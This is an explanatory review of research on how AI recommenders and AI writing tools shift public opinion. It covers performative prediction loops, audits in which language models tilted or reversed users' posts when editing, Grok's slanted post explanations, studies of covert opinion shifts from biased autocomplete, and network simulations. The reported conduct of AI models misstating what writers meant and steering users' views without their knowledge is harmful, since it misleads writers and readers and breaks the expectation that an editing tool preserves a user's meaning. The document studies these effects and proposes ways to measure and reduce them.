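An AI that exaggerates or has a fixed neutral point never changes, but the platform in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) keeps learning. It predicts each person's opinion, for example on smoking or a proposed law, and recommends videos, podcasts and articles to match. The recommendations influence people, who then talk to their friends, and the platform retrains on the resulting opinions. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction because the prediction helps bring about the outcome it describes.

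The model has two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per retraining:

1. Each person's starting opinion for the period is (1−β) times their innate opinion plus β times the platform's prediction for them. The number β is their susceptibility to the platform.
2. People discuss the issue for a number of rounds. This is the inner loop, and it follows the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with people returning to their starting opinion for that period. Wu and colleagues use a susceptibility to peers, α, which is 1−λ in the notation used here.
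3. The platform observes everyone's opinion at the end of the discussion and uses it to make the next prediction.

Most of the theorems assume "perfect prediction", which means that the platform's prediction for each person is exactly the opinion that person last expressed, so the platform adds no opinion of its own.

Wu and colleagues prove that the process settles at a unique outcome if the network is connected and at least one person is even slightly stubborn. When everyone also has the same number of friends, the same α and the same β (with both strictly between 0 and 1), the average opinion stays equal to the average innate opinion, and the variance falls as β increases. Their main theorem shows that, for any connected network where everyone's α is strictly between 0 and 1, all opinions converge to the same value as β approaches 1 for everyone, whereas without the platform the same stubborn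 people would go on disagreeing.

### Why accurate predictions homogenise opinion

Suppose two equal groups start with opinions of 0.35 and 0.55. Everyone has ten friends, nine in their own group and one in the other, and λ = 0.3. One long discussion reduces the gap from 0.200 to 0.136, after which stubbornness prevents further change. The platform then records these opinions and feeds them back. If β = 1, the groups start the next discussion 0.136 apart and end it 0.093 apart. The gap keeps shrinking by about a third with each retraining.

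Each prediction is accurate, but it describes a person's opinion after their friends have influenced it. By reinforcing that opinion, the platform replaces the innate opinion to which a stubborn person would otherwise have returned. Stubborn people still resist influence within each period, but the opinion they hold on to is now one their friends have already changed.

When β is below 1, innate opinions keep some of their weight. If discussion alone leaves a fraction r of the original gap, the long-run gap is r(1−β)/(1−βr) times the original. This formula follows from the paper's solution for regular networks. The table uses it and includes the standard AI for comparison.

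| | Long-run average | Long-run gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| Standard AI that tilts messages | 0.466 | 0.133 |
| Accurate predictor, β = 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.103 |
| Accurate predictor, β = 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.035 |
| Accurate predictor, β = 0.99 | 0.450 | 0.004 |

The AI with a fixed tilt moves the average opinion but barely changes the gap. The accurate predictor closes the gap without moving the average, so an audit for directional bias would find none.

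However, the average can move if people differ. A calculation from the main theorem shows that, as β approaches 1 and discussions are long, each person's influence on the consensus is proportional to their social power times λ/(1−λ). With equal social power, someone with λ = 0.5 has nine times as much influence as someone with λ = 0.1. Suppose half of a well-mixed population has λ = 0.5 and starts at 0.60, and the other half has λ = 0.1 and starts at 0.30. The long-run average would be 0.55 without the platform and 0.57 with it. The platform moves the average slightly towards the stubborn half's starting opinion, even though it is not biased towards either side.

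The homogenising effect depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5, where people give up half of their innate opinion to the platform, the gap is only a quarter smaller than it is without AI. People reach consensus only if they give up almost all of their innate opinion, and Wu and colleagues do not estimate how susceptible real people are.

### Influence between people who never meet

A platform rarely observes everyone. Wu and colleagues also consider one that observes only some people's opinions and uses their average as its prediction for everyone else. They prove that a change in one observed person's innate opinion then affects even an unobserved person who ignores all their friends, as long as the unobserved person is somewhat susceptible to the platform. If β = 1 for everyone, the whole population reaches consensus even if none of the unobserved people listen to their friends, provided the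 observed people are partly open to theirs.

*How predictions drive consensus*, from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, gives the example of someone who looks at five products on Amazon and buys a laptop. The next day, a stranger views the same five products, and Amazon recommends that laptop. The platform has in effect added a network link between the two people.

These links also spread deliberate steering. In another theorem, everyone is connected to everyone, and the platform predicts accurately for all but one person, to whom it always assigns a chosen opinion. This affects even someone who ignores the platform, and the effect grows with other people's susceptibility to it. Suppose 100 people start at 0 with λ = 0.3, and the platform always predicts 1 for one fully susceptible person. Someone who ignores the platform ends at 0.007 if the other 98 also ignore it, but at 0.046 if those 98 have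 β = 0.9. Accurate predictions for the 98 preserve whatever they picked up from the steered person, and they keep passing it on.

### Simulations with real networks

Wu and colleagues tested whether the results hold when prediction is imperfect, using two semi-synthetic simulations with real networks and starting opinions but simulated influence. One used 2,163 members of the social network Pokec, with opinions based on sentiment scores for what they wrote about smoking in their profiles. The other used 1,789 connected Yelp users who had reviewed the Acme Oyster House, with their star ratings as opinions.

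The simulated platform retrained 50 times, with 100 rounds of discussion each time. It either predicted opinions perfectly or observed the opinions of 80% of people and predicted the rest using the average, a linear regression or a machine-learning method called gradient boosting. With β = 1, the variance of opinions fell to about zero under all four methods. Under perfect prediction, the variance also fell steadily as β rose, even though the Yelp network does not meet the theorem's condition that everyone has the same number of friends.

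These simulations support the mathematics more than they support any claim about Yelp or Pokec. The researchers chose the average susceptibility to peers, about 0.9 (equivalent to λ = 0.1), instead of estimating it. They also assumed that predictions always draw people towards the predicted opinion, but a recommendation that annoyed people or made them curious about the other side would break the loop.

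### Retraining an intermediary

The platform in this model is an adaptive extra source, but the same question arises for an intermediary that edits messages. Suppose developers periodically reset the standard AI's neutral point to the average of the messages it has recently produced. With λ = 0.1, the public's average opinion first rises from 0.45 to 0.503. Retraining then lowers the neutral point from 0.80 to 0.509, and the average opinion falls back to 0.459. After a few more retrainings, the AI has lost its tilt by learning from the public, and stubbornness has brought the average opinion back to almost exactly 0.45.

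Without stubbornness, retraining removes the tilt but doesn't reverse the shift in opinion it has already caused. If the first retraining comes after ten rounds, the average opinion has already reached 0.514, and it stays near 0.515 from then on because nothing draws people back to their original opinions.

Retraining could also move people further than a fixed neutral point does if something else, such as a developer's guidelines, preserves the tilt. If the neutral point always stayed 0.35 above the public's current average, the AI would have the same effect as the constant offset of 0.007 discussed earlier. The effect of learning from users therefore depends on whether the AI copies their average opinion or keeps a fixed distance from it.

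## Measured bias in AI-handled messages and its effect on readers

The standard example assumes values for the neutral point and the pull. Realistic values have to come from measurements of what AI does to people's messages. An AI writing tool can have three effects, and each enters an opinion model in a different place. It can change the opinion in the text, which the transformation f describes. It can change the writer's own opinion. It can also make a message more persuasive, which changes how much weight the reader gives it.

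### The editing audit

Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine language models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families rewrite human-written texts on 13 contested topics. Anyone can download all of the models except OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. One task was to improve short Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. The other was to turn one-sentence arguments from the web into posts about abortion or seven other topics, such as gun control and the death penalty.

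Every model had a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning, but the request varied. For the Twitter posts, the request was for an improved, more polished or more engaging version, and asking for a more engaging post arguably encourages some exaggeration.

To compare the texts before and after, the researchers gave each one an opinion score between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). The score relies on embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, the researchers averaged the lists for human-written texts labelled "in favour", and did the same for those labelled "against". A new text scores close to 1 if its list is much more similar to the "in favour" average than to the "against" average. The final score combines five such classifiers, each with a different embedding model, and gives more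 weight to the more accurate ones.

The bias is the score of the edited text minus the score of the original. The model gemma-3-12b-it moved posts towards "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics and towards "against" on atheism. Most other models showed similar patterns, although a few combinations of model and topic had no statistically significant bias. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) summarise an earlier version of the work in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*. They report that the models favoured positions including gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and pushed against others including atheism and the death penalty.

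Most of these directions look left-leaning, but gemma-3-12b-it favoured both Clinton and Trump. This may be because the models make posts more positive, which helps whichever side is easier to express in uplifting language. That would also fit the result for atheism, since many of the posts against it are devotional.

A model's stated opinion is a poor predictor of how it will edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues prompted the models to make a statement about each topic and scored the answers in the same way. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and its editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for about 17% of the variation in editing bias. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, but the models shifted posts against it when editing.

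### Reversed posts

The main results leave out every edit that moved a text to the other side of the midpoint, because people would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts them. Tsirtsis and colleagues report these reversals separately, and the table gives the rates for two models. The figures for gun control, marijuana and the death penalty come from the task of drafting a post from an argument, and the others come from the task of improving a post.

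| Topic | gemma-3-12b-it: against → in favour | gemma-3-12b-it: in favour → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → in favour | gpt-5.6-luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 26.0% | 1.3% | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
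| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

On most topics, the models reversed posts on one side far more often than posts on the other. gpt-5.6-luna reversed fewer posts than gemma-3-12b-it on every topic, but still reversed about a fifth of the posts against feminism.

Some reversals are obvious to any reader. When a Twitter user asked whether the country was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 as president, Qwen3-32B rewrote the post to celebrate her experience and resilience, and the score rose from 0.035 to 0.985. Other reversals happen because the model misses sarcasm. A Ministral model turned a mock-alarmed post about melting ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, into a sincere call for climate action.

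The yes-or-no models described earlier can use these rates directly. If people posted whatever gpt-5.6-luna returned, 18.8% of posts against feminism would read as support for it. That is well above one in nine (about 11%), the rate at which even a unanimous "no" collapses under the majority-of-three rule.

Writers would presumably notice most reversals. If they caught nine out of ten and posted their own version instead, the AI's combined effect would be a 2.0% pull towards a neutral point of 0.95, which is the same pull as in the standard example but with a somewhat higher neutral point. With gemma-3-12b-it, writers would have to catch about 82% of reversals to keep the rate below one in nine. The audit involved no writers, so it did not measure how many they would catch.

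### What the opinion score measures

The score runs from 0 to 1, like an opinion in the models, but it is a classifier's confidence that a text belongs with the supporting ones. Tsirtsis and colleagues calibrated it against labels that record only which side a text is on, so the procedure doesn't distinguish mild support from passionate support. For example, a lukewarm but clear endorsement could score higher than a passionate one full of irony.

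In one published example, a supporter of Hillary Clinton joked that she should stop emailing him but added a hashtag about still voting for her. Qwen3-32B made the promise to vote more explicit, and the score rose from 0.718 to 0.984, although the writer supported Clinton just as much before the edit. In another example, someone worried about becoming a vicar because people kept asking about it. The AI's version asked for prayers, and the score on atheism fell from 0.231 to 0.061, although neither version mentions atheism.

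Clearer wording alone could therefore produce an apparent directional bias. Suppose that supporters tend to write ambiguously and score 0.75 on average, while an equal number of opponents write bluntly and score 0.10. If an AI made everyone's position clearer, supporters might rise to 0.95, while opponents could fall only slightly, perhaps to 0.05. The overall average would rise by 0.075 without any change in the opinions expressed.

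Clearer wording cannot explain the reversals, because it should make a text harder to misclassify. Classification errors explain some of them. The combined classifiers were right about 86.6% of the human-written Twitter posts and 90.1% of the web arguments, with the lowest accuracy, 81.6%, on feminism. The researchers edited only texts that the classifiers had got right, but they did not screen the edited versions in the same way. To produce reversal rates of 60.8% and 0.4%, however, the errors would have to be much more likely on one side than the other, perhaps because the AI's upbeat style resembled feminist posts regardless of content.

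Tsirtsis and colleagues found evidence that the measured biases were not purely an artefact of style. They added a sentence to gemma-3-12b-it's instructions, in seven versions ranging from strong support for conservative views to strong support for liberal ones, and the biases moved as expected. The bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instruction became more conservative, and the biases on Clinton and Trump moved in opposite directions.

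The score thus responds to real political content, and the direction of the bias is fairly credible on topics with very unequal reversal rates. Its size is much less certain, because an increase of 0.1 in the score may not mean that a reader would see the writer as 10 points more supportive on a 100-point scale. This matters for the network simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, which use the scores as opinions.

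### Grok's explanations of posts

The audit of X's "Explain this post" measured which side Grok's added context supports. Tsirtsis and colleagues took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, each from a different account. They sent each post to a Grok model five times, using X's published prompt and with web search on. Each response contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. Another language model, gpt-5.4, classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

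For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimate the difference in support between the two kinds of post, which they call the support bias, at 24 percentage points. The corresponding difference in opposition was 4 percentage points.

Grok's context therefore favoured the author's side in both cases, but more so for pro-life authors. This combines something like exaggeration with a directional bias.

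The researchers then removed the four content guidelines in X's prompt one at a time. Most of the bias came from the third, a request for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias was statistically significant. A request for relevant context made more of the claims neutral, while a request for scientific evidence made fewer of them neutral.

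These results show that a neutral point can move easily. The editing models tilted abortion posts towards support, while Grok, under X's instructions, tilted its explanations towards opposition. A platform could change the direction of the tilt by rewriting one sentence of the instructions, but most of the opinion models assume that ν stays fixed while people talk.

The evidence is rather limited. The posts date from 2016 and cover one topic, and because there are only 78, the 95% interval for the support bias runs from 0.09 to 0.38. The result also depends on how gpt-5.4 classified support, using five examples per category, one of which appears twice. No human readers took part, so the audit does not show whether explanations that support a post's side persuade readers or make the post's author seem more extreme.

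### How readers perceive AI-assisted writers

The models define f as the opinion a receiver perceives. Röttger and colleagues come closer to measuring this because they used human readers. In the main study, 1,501 writers each received three propositions from a pool of 100 about British politics, balanced between left and right. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph, and the writer could edit it.

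The writers changed only 23% of these paragraphs, and most of their edits were tiny. The median edited paragraph scored 96% on a standard measure of similarity to the AI's original.

A separate group of 10,017 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing about the AI. They rated 29 aspects of the text and its writer, and each paragraph received about ten sets of ratings. The main comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those AI versions would be unlikely to reach anyone.

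AI assistance changed the ratings on all 29 aspects. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. Readers also saw the writers as more hopeful and less angry, and more often as well educated and well paid. The three AI models nearly always changed perceptions in the same direction.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves. They found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate overall, although a more extreme impression could be more accurate if people usually understate their opinions.

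The distortion was smaller when the writer supplied more material. Averaged over the 20 aspects measured on a 100-point scale, it was 10.5 points when the AI had only a numerical rating and 10.2 when it had the list of reasons. It fell to 6.0 when the AI improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. The 4.5-point figure for extremity pools all of these conditions, so a tool that only polishes finished posts probably exaggerates less than that.

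The distortion also depended on how the person wrote without help. Writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile of perceived confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. Applying the same transformation to every writer misses this difference.

### Exaggeration and directional bias together

Röttger and colleagues mainly found exaggeration, whereas Tsirtsis and colleagues found directional bias, largely because they calculated different things. Röttger and colleagues measured extremity, the distance of a perceived opinion from the midpoint in either direction. Averaging extremity over many propositions shows exaggeration but can hide a bias toward one side. In their editing audit, Tsirtsis and colleagues averaged signed changes within each topic, so equal exaggeration in messages from supporters and opponents would largely cancel out.

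One AI could produce both results. If it moved the apparent opinions of a proposal's supporters from 0.70 to 0.76 and those of its opponents from 0.30 to 0.27, writers would seem 4.5 points more extreme on average, as in Röttger and colleagues' main study. With equal numbers on each side, the average apparent opinion would also rise by 1.5 points, about twice the one-off bias in the standard example.

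Only posts from the disfavoured side can separate tilt from exaggeration. On feminism, gemma-3-12b-it mostly raised the scores of opposing posts, so the tilt was stronger than any exaggeration. Splitting Röttger and colleagues' reader ratings by proposition and by the writer's side would show whether the same happens with longer paragraphs that writers have approved. It would also give modellers a signed measure of f based on human perception, which they badly need.

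The exaggeration may be large enough to affect the models' results. If the average human-written paragraph seemed 25 points from the midpoint, an extra 4.5 points would multiply that distance by s = 1.18. That would carry opinions to the end of the scale in a like-minded group with stubbornness λ = 0.1, but not in one with λ = 0.3.

Some evidence also suggests that AI makes opinions more neutral. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 could use gpt-4o-mini. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common among people who used the model extensively. In the linear rule, this would be a pull towards a neutral point of 0.5. But participants chose how much to use the AI, and people without a firm view may have relied on it more, so the AI may not have caused the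 difference.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three language models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When the students revised their own essays, the changes in meaning were small and went in many directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in one direction that was similar across all three. This direction describes a shift in overall meaning, not simply a shift for or against self-driving cars.

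Some of these changes came from requests to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku made the conclusion firmer by dropping the "perhaps". It also reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which no longer supported the conclusion.

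### Attempts to reduce the distortion

Writers in Röttger and colleagues' study did not want to seem more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that made them look that way. When asked how far they would accept various distortions, they gave an average answer of 81 out of 100 for clearer writing but only 35 for more extreme political opinions.

A second study with 669 writers tested whether a warning would help. Some writers had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Depending on their group, they read that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, or both. None of the messages significantly changed how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own, so lack of awareness alone probably doesn't explain their choices.

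A third study, with 769 new writers, tested whether the AI's output could be changed. It used only lists of reasons as input, because exaggeration had been strongest with them. Without any intervention, the AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction not to distort the writer's position, the figure was 6.2 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The editing audit similarly found that a standing instruction to preserve meaning did not prevent bias.

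Selecting among several drafts, a method called reranking, worked better. Röttger and colleagues used the ratings from their main study to train two models. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem to readers, and the other used the list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The AI then produced several candidate paragraphs, and the system chose the one whose predicted extremity best matched the prediction for the writer's own. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 to 3.4 points.

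Reranking also made the tool less attractive to writers, who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking. Readers who find a paragraph more extreme also tend to find it more confident and clearer, so making the paragraphs less extreme also shrank the AI's boost to perceived confidence and clarity, by about 27% each. Developers who compete for users therefore have little commercial reason to adopt this method, although it shows that they could remove much of the exaggeration.

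A platform might instead ask a second AI to check whether each edit preserves the original meaning, but this check could easily miss small changes. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as turning "some streams" into "all streams", and asked four language models whether the meaning had stayed the same. The models wrongly approved the change much more often when another model had also reworded the surrounding text. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong approvals rose from 12 of 73 passages to 60 of 77. In one case, its response mentioned that "often" had become "always" but described the shift as minor.

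The models caught many more altered passages when given a short checklist of changes to look for in certainty, frequency and scope. With the checklist, DeepSeek approved only one of 78 altered passages, but another model still approved 19 of 80. The checklist may also have made the models reject harmless rewording, which the experiment barely tested.

Smaller edits would be easier for writers to check themselves. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) observe that language models scatter many edits through a text and often change its meaning, while human editors make self-contained changes that preserve it. They trained a model to suggest edits sentence by sentence, so that a writer can accept or reject each one separately. They aimed to make arguments more appropriate for a discussion, and the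 method's effect on political bias has not yet been tested.

### Effects on the writer

A biased writing tool can also change what its user believes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) showed this early on in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. As they typed, two thirds saw suggestions from GPT-3, which they could accept one word at a time. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

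The suggestions had a large effect on the text. People who saw favourable suggestions were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that social media is good, and critical suggestions had a similar effect in the other direction. Each kind of suggestion moved the opinion in the posts by about 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.145 on the scale from 0 to 1. Haste explains part of this, since people who finished quickly were more affected, but the effect was still 0.20 on the scale from −1 to 1 among those who took four to six minutes.

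Afterwards, the participants answered a survey without the AI's help. Among those who had seen favourable suggestions, 45% answered that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group. Survey answers shifted by 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable version and 0.19 for the critical one, while the opinions in the posts shifted by about 0.5. If the two measures are comparable, the writers' own opinions moved roughly 40% as much as the opinions in their posts.

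Only 30% of people who disagreed with the AI and 10% of those who agreed with it recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, to avoid making them feel committed to an answer. A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others addressed this and several other gaps in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of an unassisted group, a difference of about 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1.

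Another group read the same AI arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect than seeing them as live suggestions while writing. Dolan also reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with suggestions from GPT-4. The opinions of those who had suggestions moved towards the AI's side, while those of the unassisted group did not. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. About three quarters of the people who had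 AI suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

These shifts are many times larger than the standard example's one-off bias of 0.007, but the researchers deliberately gave the AI a strong slant. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the AI suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant with a slight, unintended bias would presumably have a much smaller effect.

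The averaging models leave open whether the AI's transformation applies to the weight people give their own opinions, and the experiments bear on this question. In the earlier calculation with λ = 0.1, the amplification factor was 7.6 if the transformation applies to that weight and 4.1 if it doesn't. If writers' opinions move 40% as much as their texts, the factor is about 5.6.

How long the shift lasts also matters, but both studies measured opinions soon after writing. If people drift back within days, the effect is like that of any other message they have heard. If the shift lasts, the AI has reset their starting opinions, and stubbornness protects them much less.

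### Effects on the reader

Röttger and colleagues ran two further studies to test whether AI assistance changes how readers respond to a message. In a trust game, 802 readers received 20 pence in each round and decided how much to give to the author of a paragraph, who would supposedly receive triple that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

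The last study measured persuasion by asking almost 8,000 readers for their opinion on a political proposition before and after they read a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, readers moved 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position when its writer had AI assistance than when the writer had worked alone.

Both effects were concentrated in paragraphs where the AI had changed readers' perceptions most. These paragraphs had a persuasion advantage of 2.87 points, while those with little distortion had no significant advantage. This doesn't prove that exaggeration made the paragraphs more persuasive, because the researchers measured distortion as the average change across 20 aspects, including clarity and informativeness as well as extremity. The AI also changed weak writing more than strong writing, so the highly distorted pairs probably included many poor human paragraphs that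 were easy to improve.

In an opinion model, a more persuasive message carries more weight. If people with all kinds of opinions used AI equally, its advantage in persuasion would make everyone more open to influence, much like a reduction in stubbornness, without favouring either side. If λ fell from 0.30 to 0.25, for example, the amplification factor in the standard example would rise from 2.2 to 2.8, so more persuasive writing would increase the effect of any tilt in the text.

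Unequal use of AI would also bias readers. If a reader saw one paragraph on each side and only the supporter had used AI, nothing would offset the supporter's extra 1.41 points. That is 0.014 on the scale from 0 to 1, twice the one-off bias in the standard example, and it would occur even if the AI had preserved the supporter's opinion exactly.

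## Simulations on real networks and with language-model agents

The editing audit measured how language models change single posts, and the averaging models show how such changes could accumulate. Tsirtsis and colleagues combined the two by simulating an AI editor on networks copied from real platforms. Other researchers have replaced the equations with language models that simulate people and express their opinions as text. These simulations are richer but harder to interpret, because opinions often drift even without an intermediary.

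### An AI editor on the Twitter network

The main network comes from Twitter and has 81,306 users and 1,768,149 follower ties. Before each simulation, the researchers picked a random share of users as adopters. The model gemma-3-12b-it edited all of the adopters' posts and no one else's.

Users revise their opinions by the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with the AI transformation f built into it, but f is now a curve fitted to real edits. To estimate f at 0.30, for example, the method averages the scores of edited posts whose originals scored near 0.30, giving more weight to those whose originals scored closest. The curve's effect can vary along the scale, tilting opinions in one part and exaggerating them in another.

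The researchers generated the users' starting opinions artificially. They gave a chosen share of users a positive leaning and the rest a negative one, then drew opinions from a bell curve centred on 0.75 for the positive group and 0.25 for the negative group. They also drew each user's stubbornness from a narrow bell curve around a chosen average. They ran each simulation for 100 steps and repeated it with 20 random seeds.

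In the main setting, 40% of users lean positive and average stubbornness is 0.3, which gives a starting average opinion of 0.45, as in the standard example. On abortion, the average stayed on the "against" side without the AI and rose as adoption increased. At 60% adoption, the long-run average was generally higher for topics where the AI was more biased towards "in favour".

Tsirtsis and colleagues then varied stubbornness and the share of positive users, comparing 60% adoption with none. Adoption always shifted opinions in the direction of the AI's bias, and the shift was larger when users were less stubborn. It was largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one.

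### Where the factor of 8.9 comes from

The largest shift they report is 8.9 times the one-off bias, in the simulations on abortion with 60% adoption. A short calculation suggests that it also requires very low stubbornness. If everyone is equally stubborn and has equal social power, the long-run average must satisfy the following equation for any transformation, straight or curved:

shift in average = (1−λ)/λ × average change the AI makes to messages once opinions have settled

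With λ = 0.3, the multiplier is 2.3, so a factor of 8.9 would require the AI to change messages nearly four times as much in the long run as it did at the start. This is possible with a curved transformation, because users start near 0.25 and 0.75 but mostly end up in between, where the AI may edit more heavily. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier is 9, and no increase is needed.

The required stubbornness could be even lower. The paper defines one-off bias as if the AI edited everyone's opinion. If the researchers kept this definition when only 60% of users adopted the AI, a factor of 8.9 would imply stubbornness of about 0.06. Either way, 8.9 is an extreme result. At 60% adoption and λ = 0.3, the standard AI would raise the average from 0.450 to 0.460, which is 2.3 times its one-off bias and well short of the midpoint.

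### Robustness checks

The results were similar on a Facebook network of 4,039 users and 88,234 friendships, and on a Google Plus network of 107,614 users and 13.7 million ties. The similarity is reassuring, but the test is fairly mild, since in the linear model the pattern of ties has little effect on the average shift when people are about equally stubborn.

A second check was whether opinions settle. They always do under the linear rule, but a fitted curve can be steep in places. Where its slope exceeds 1/(1−λ), a small difference between two users can grow from one step to the next. With λ = 0.3, this threshold is 1.43, the same as for runaway exaggeration.

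In the simulations, some users' opinions never stopped changing on Twitter and Google Plus, where ties can be one-way. Everyone's opinion settled on Facebook, where all ties are mutual. One-way ties may let a change travel in a circle, from one user through others and back to the first. With higher stubbornness, everyone's opinion settled on all three networks. The average opinion settled in every case, so the researchers' focus on it seems justified.

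The simulations also included two changes to the users' behaviour, and both had surprising effects. In one, users became less stubborn when what they heard was further from their starting opinion. The average opinion then moved less in the direction of the AI's bias, although one would expect this change to increase the AI's influence.

Part of the explanation may be that the average would have moved even without the AI. The paper reports the average reached with the AI, not the difference from a run without it. Positive users are the minority in this setting, so they hear more disagreement and lose more of their stubbornness. In a well-mixed population without an AI, if stubbornness fell by 0.05 for every 0.1 of disagreement, the average would settle at 0.36 instead of 0.45. This drop would hide part of an upward shift. It doesn't explain the result for atheism, where the AI's bias is downwards.

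In the other variant, users with stronger views were less likely to use the AI. Fewer messages passed through it, yet the average opinion moved further in the direction of its bias. Removing edits can have this effect if some of them pushed opinion the other way, for instance by making strong opponents sound even more opposed. The fitted curves therefore probably include some exaggeration as well as a directional bias.

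### Real ties, invented opinions

These simulations use real network ties and curves produced by having a language model rewrite human-written posts, but most of the rest is assumed. The datasets record who follows whom but not how much weight users give one another.

The simulations assign starting opinions at random, so a user's friends are no more likely than strangers to agree with them, whereas real friends tend to agree more often. Since exaggeration moves like-minded groups further than mixed ones, the simulations could understate how far an AI would push groups apart. The main simulations also assign AI use at random, although in reality supporters of a proposal might use AI more than its opponents.

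The model also treats a user's opinion as interchangeable with a post's score, despite the limits of that score. When a user's opinion reaches 0.40, the simulation applies the average edit made to other people's posts that scored about 0.40 in the audit.

As in the other averaging models, a step here has no defined length. Most of the 100 steps have little effect, because a population with λ = 0.3 completes most of its shift within the first five.

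Finally, the network ties never change. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) notes that earlier research mostly studied people who were already in contact, and left open how AI-altered messages affect who talks to whom. If edited posts were more pleasant to read, for example, people might keep following opponents they would otherwise have unfollowed.

### Passing text through many models

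The simulated AI applies the same curve at every step, no matter how often it has already influenced the conversation. Transmission chains test repeated editing more directly by having one copy of a language model rewrite a text, the next copy rewrite the result, and so on.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models. They started from 20 human-written texts and ran each text five times for every combination of model and instruction. The three instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, and to continue it. At every step, they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

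To find out where the chains were heading, they fitted a straight line:

value after 50 steps = I + s × starting value

This has the same form as the linear rule, but covers 50 steps at once. The chain moves toward I/(1−s), which corresponds to the neutral point ν. Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor and define its strength as 1−s, which corresponds to the pull. An AI with the standard pull of 2% per step would have an attractor strength of 0.64 in their design.

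They found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. The attractors were strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell almost to zero. Rephrasing, the task closest to improving someone's post, had weaker attractors than the other two instructions and largely preserved the variation in positivity between texts. The direction of change could also depend on the model, since GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average while GPT-4o mini lengthened them.

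The first rewrite did not always predict the later ones. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B initially produced less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. A test that measures bias after a single rewrite could likewise rank two AI editors in the wrong order. Under the linear rule, this happens when one editor has a stronger pull and the other has a more extreme neutral point.

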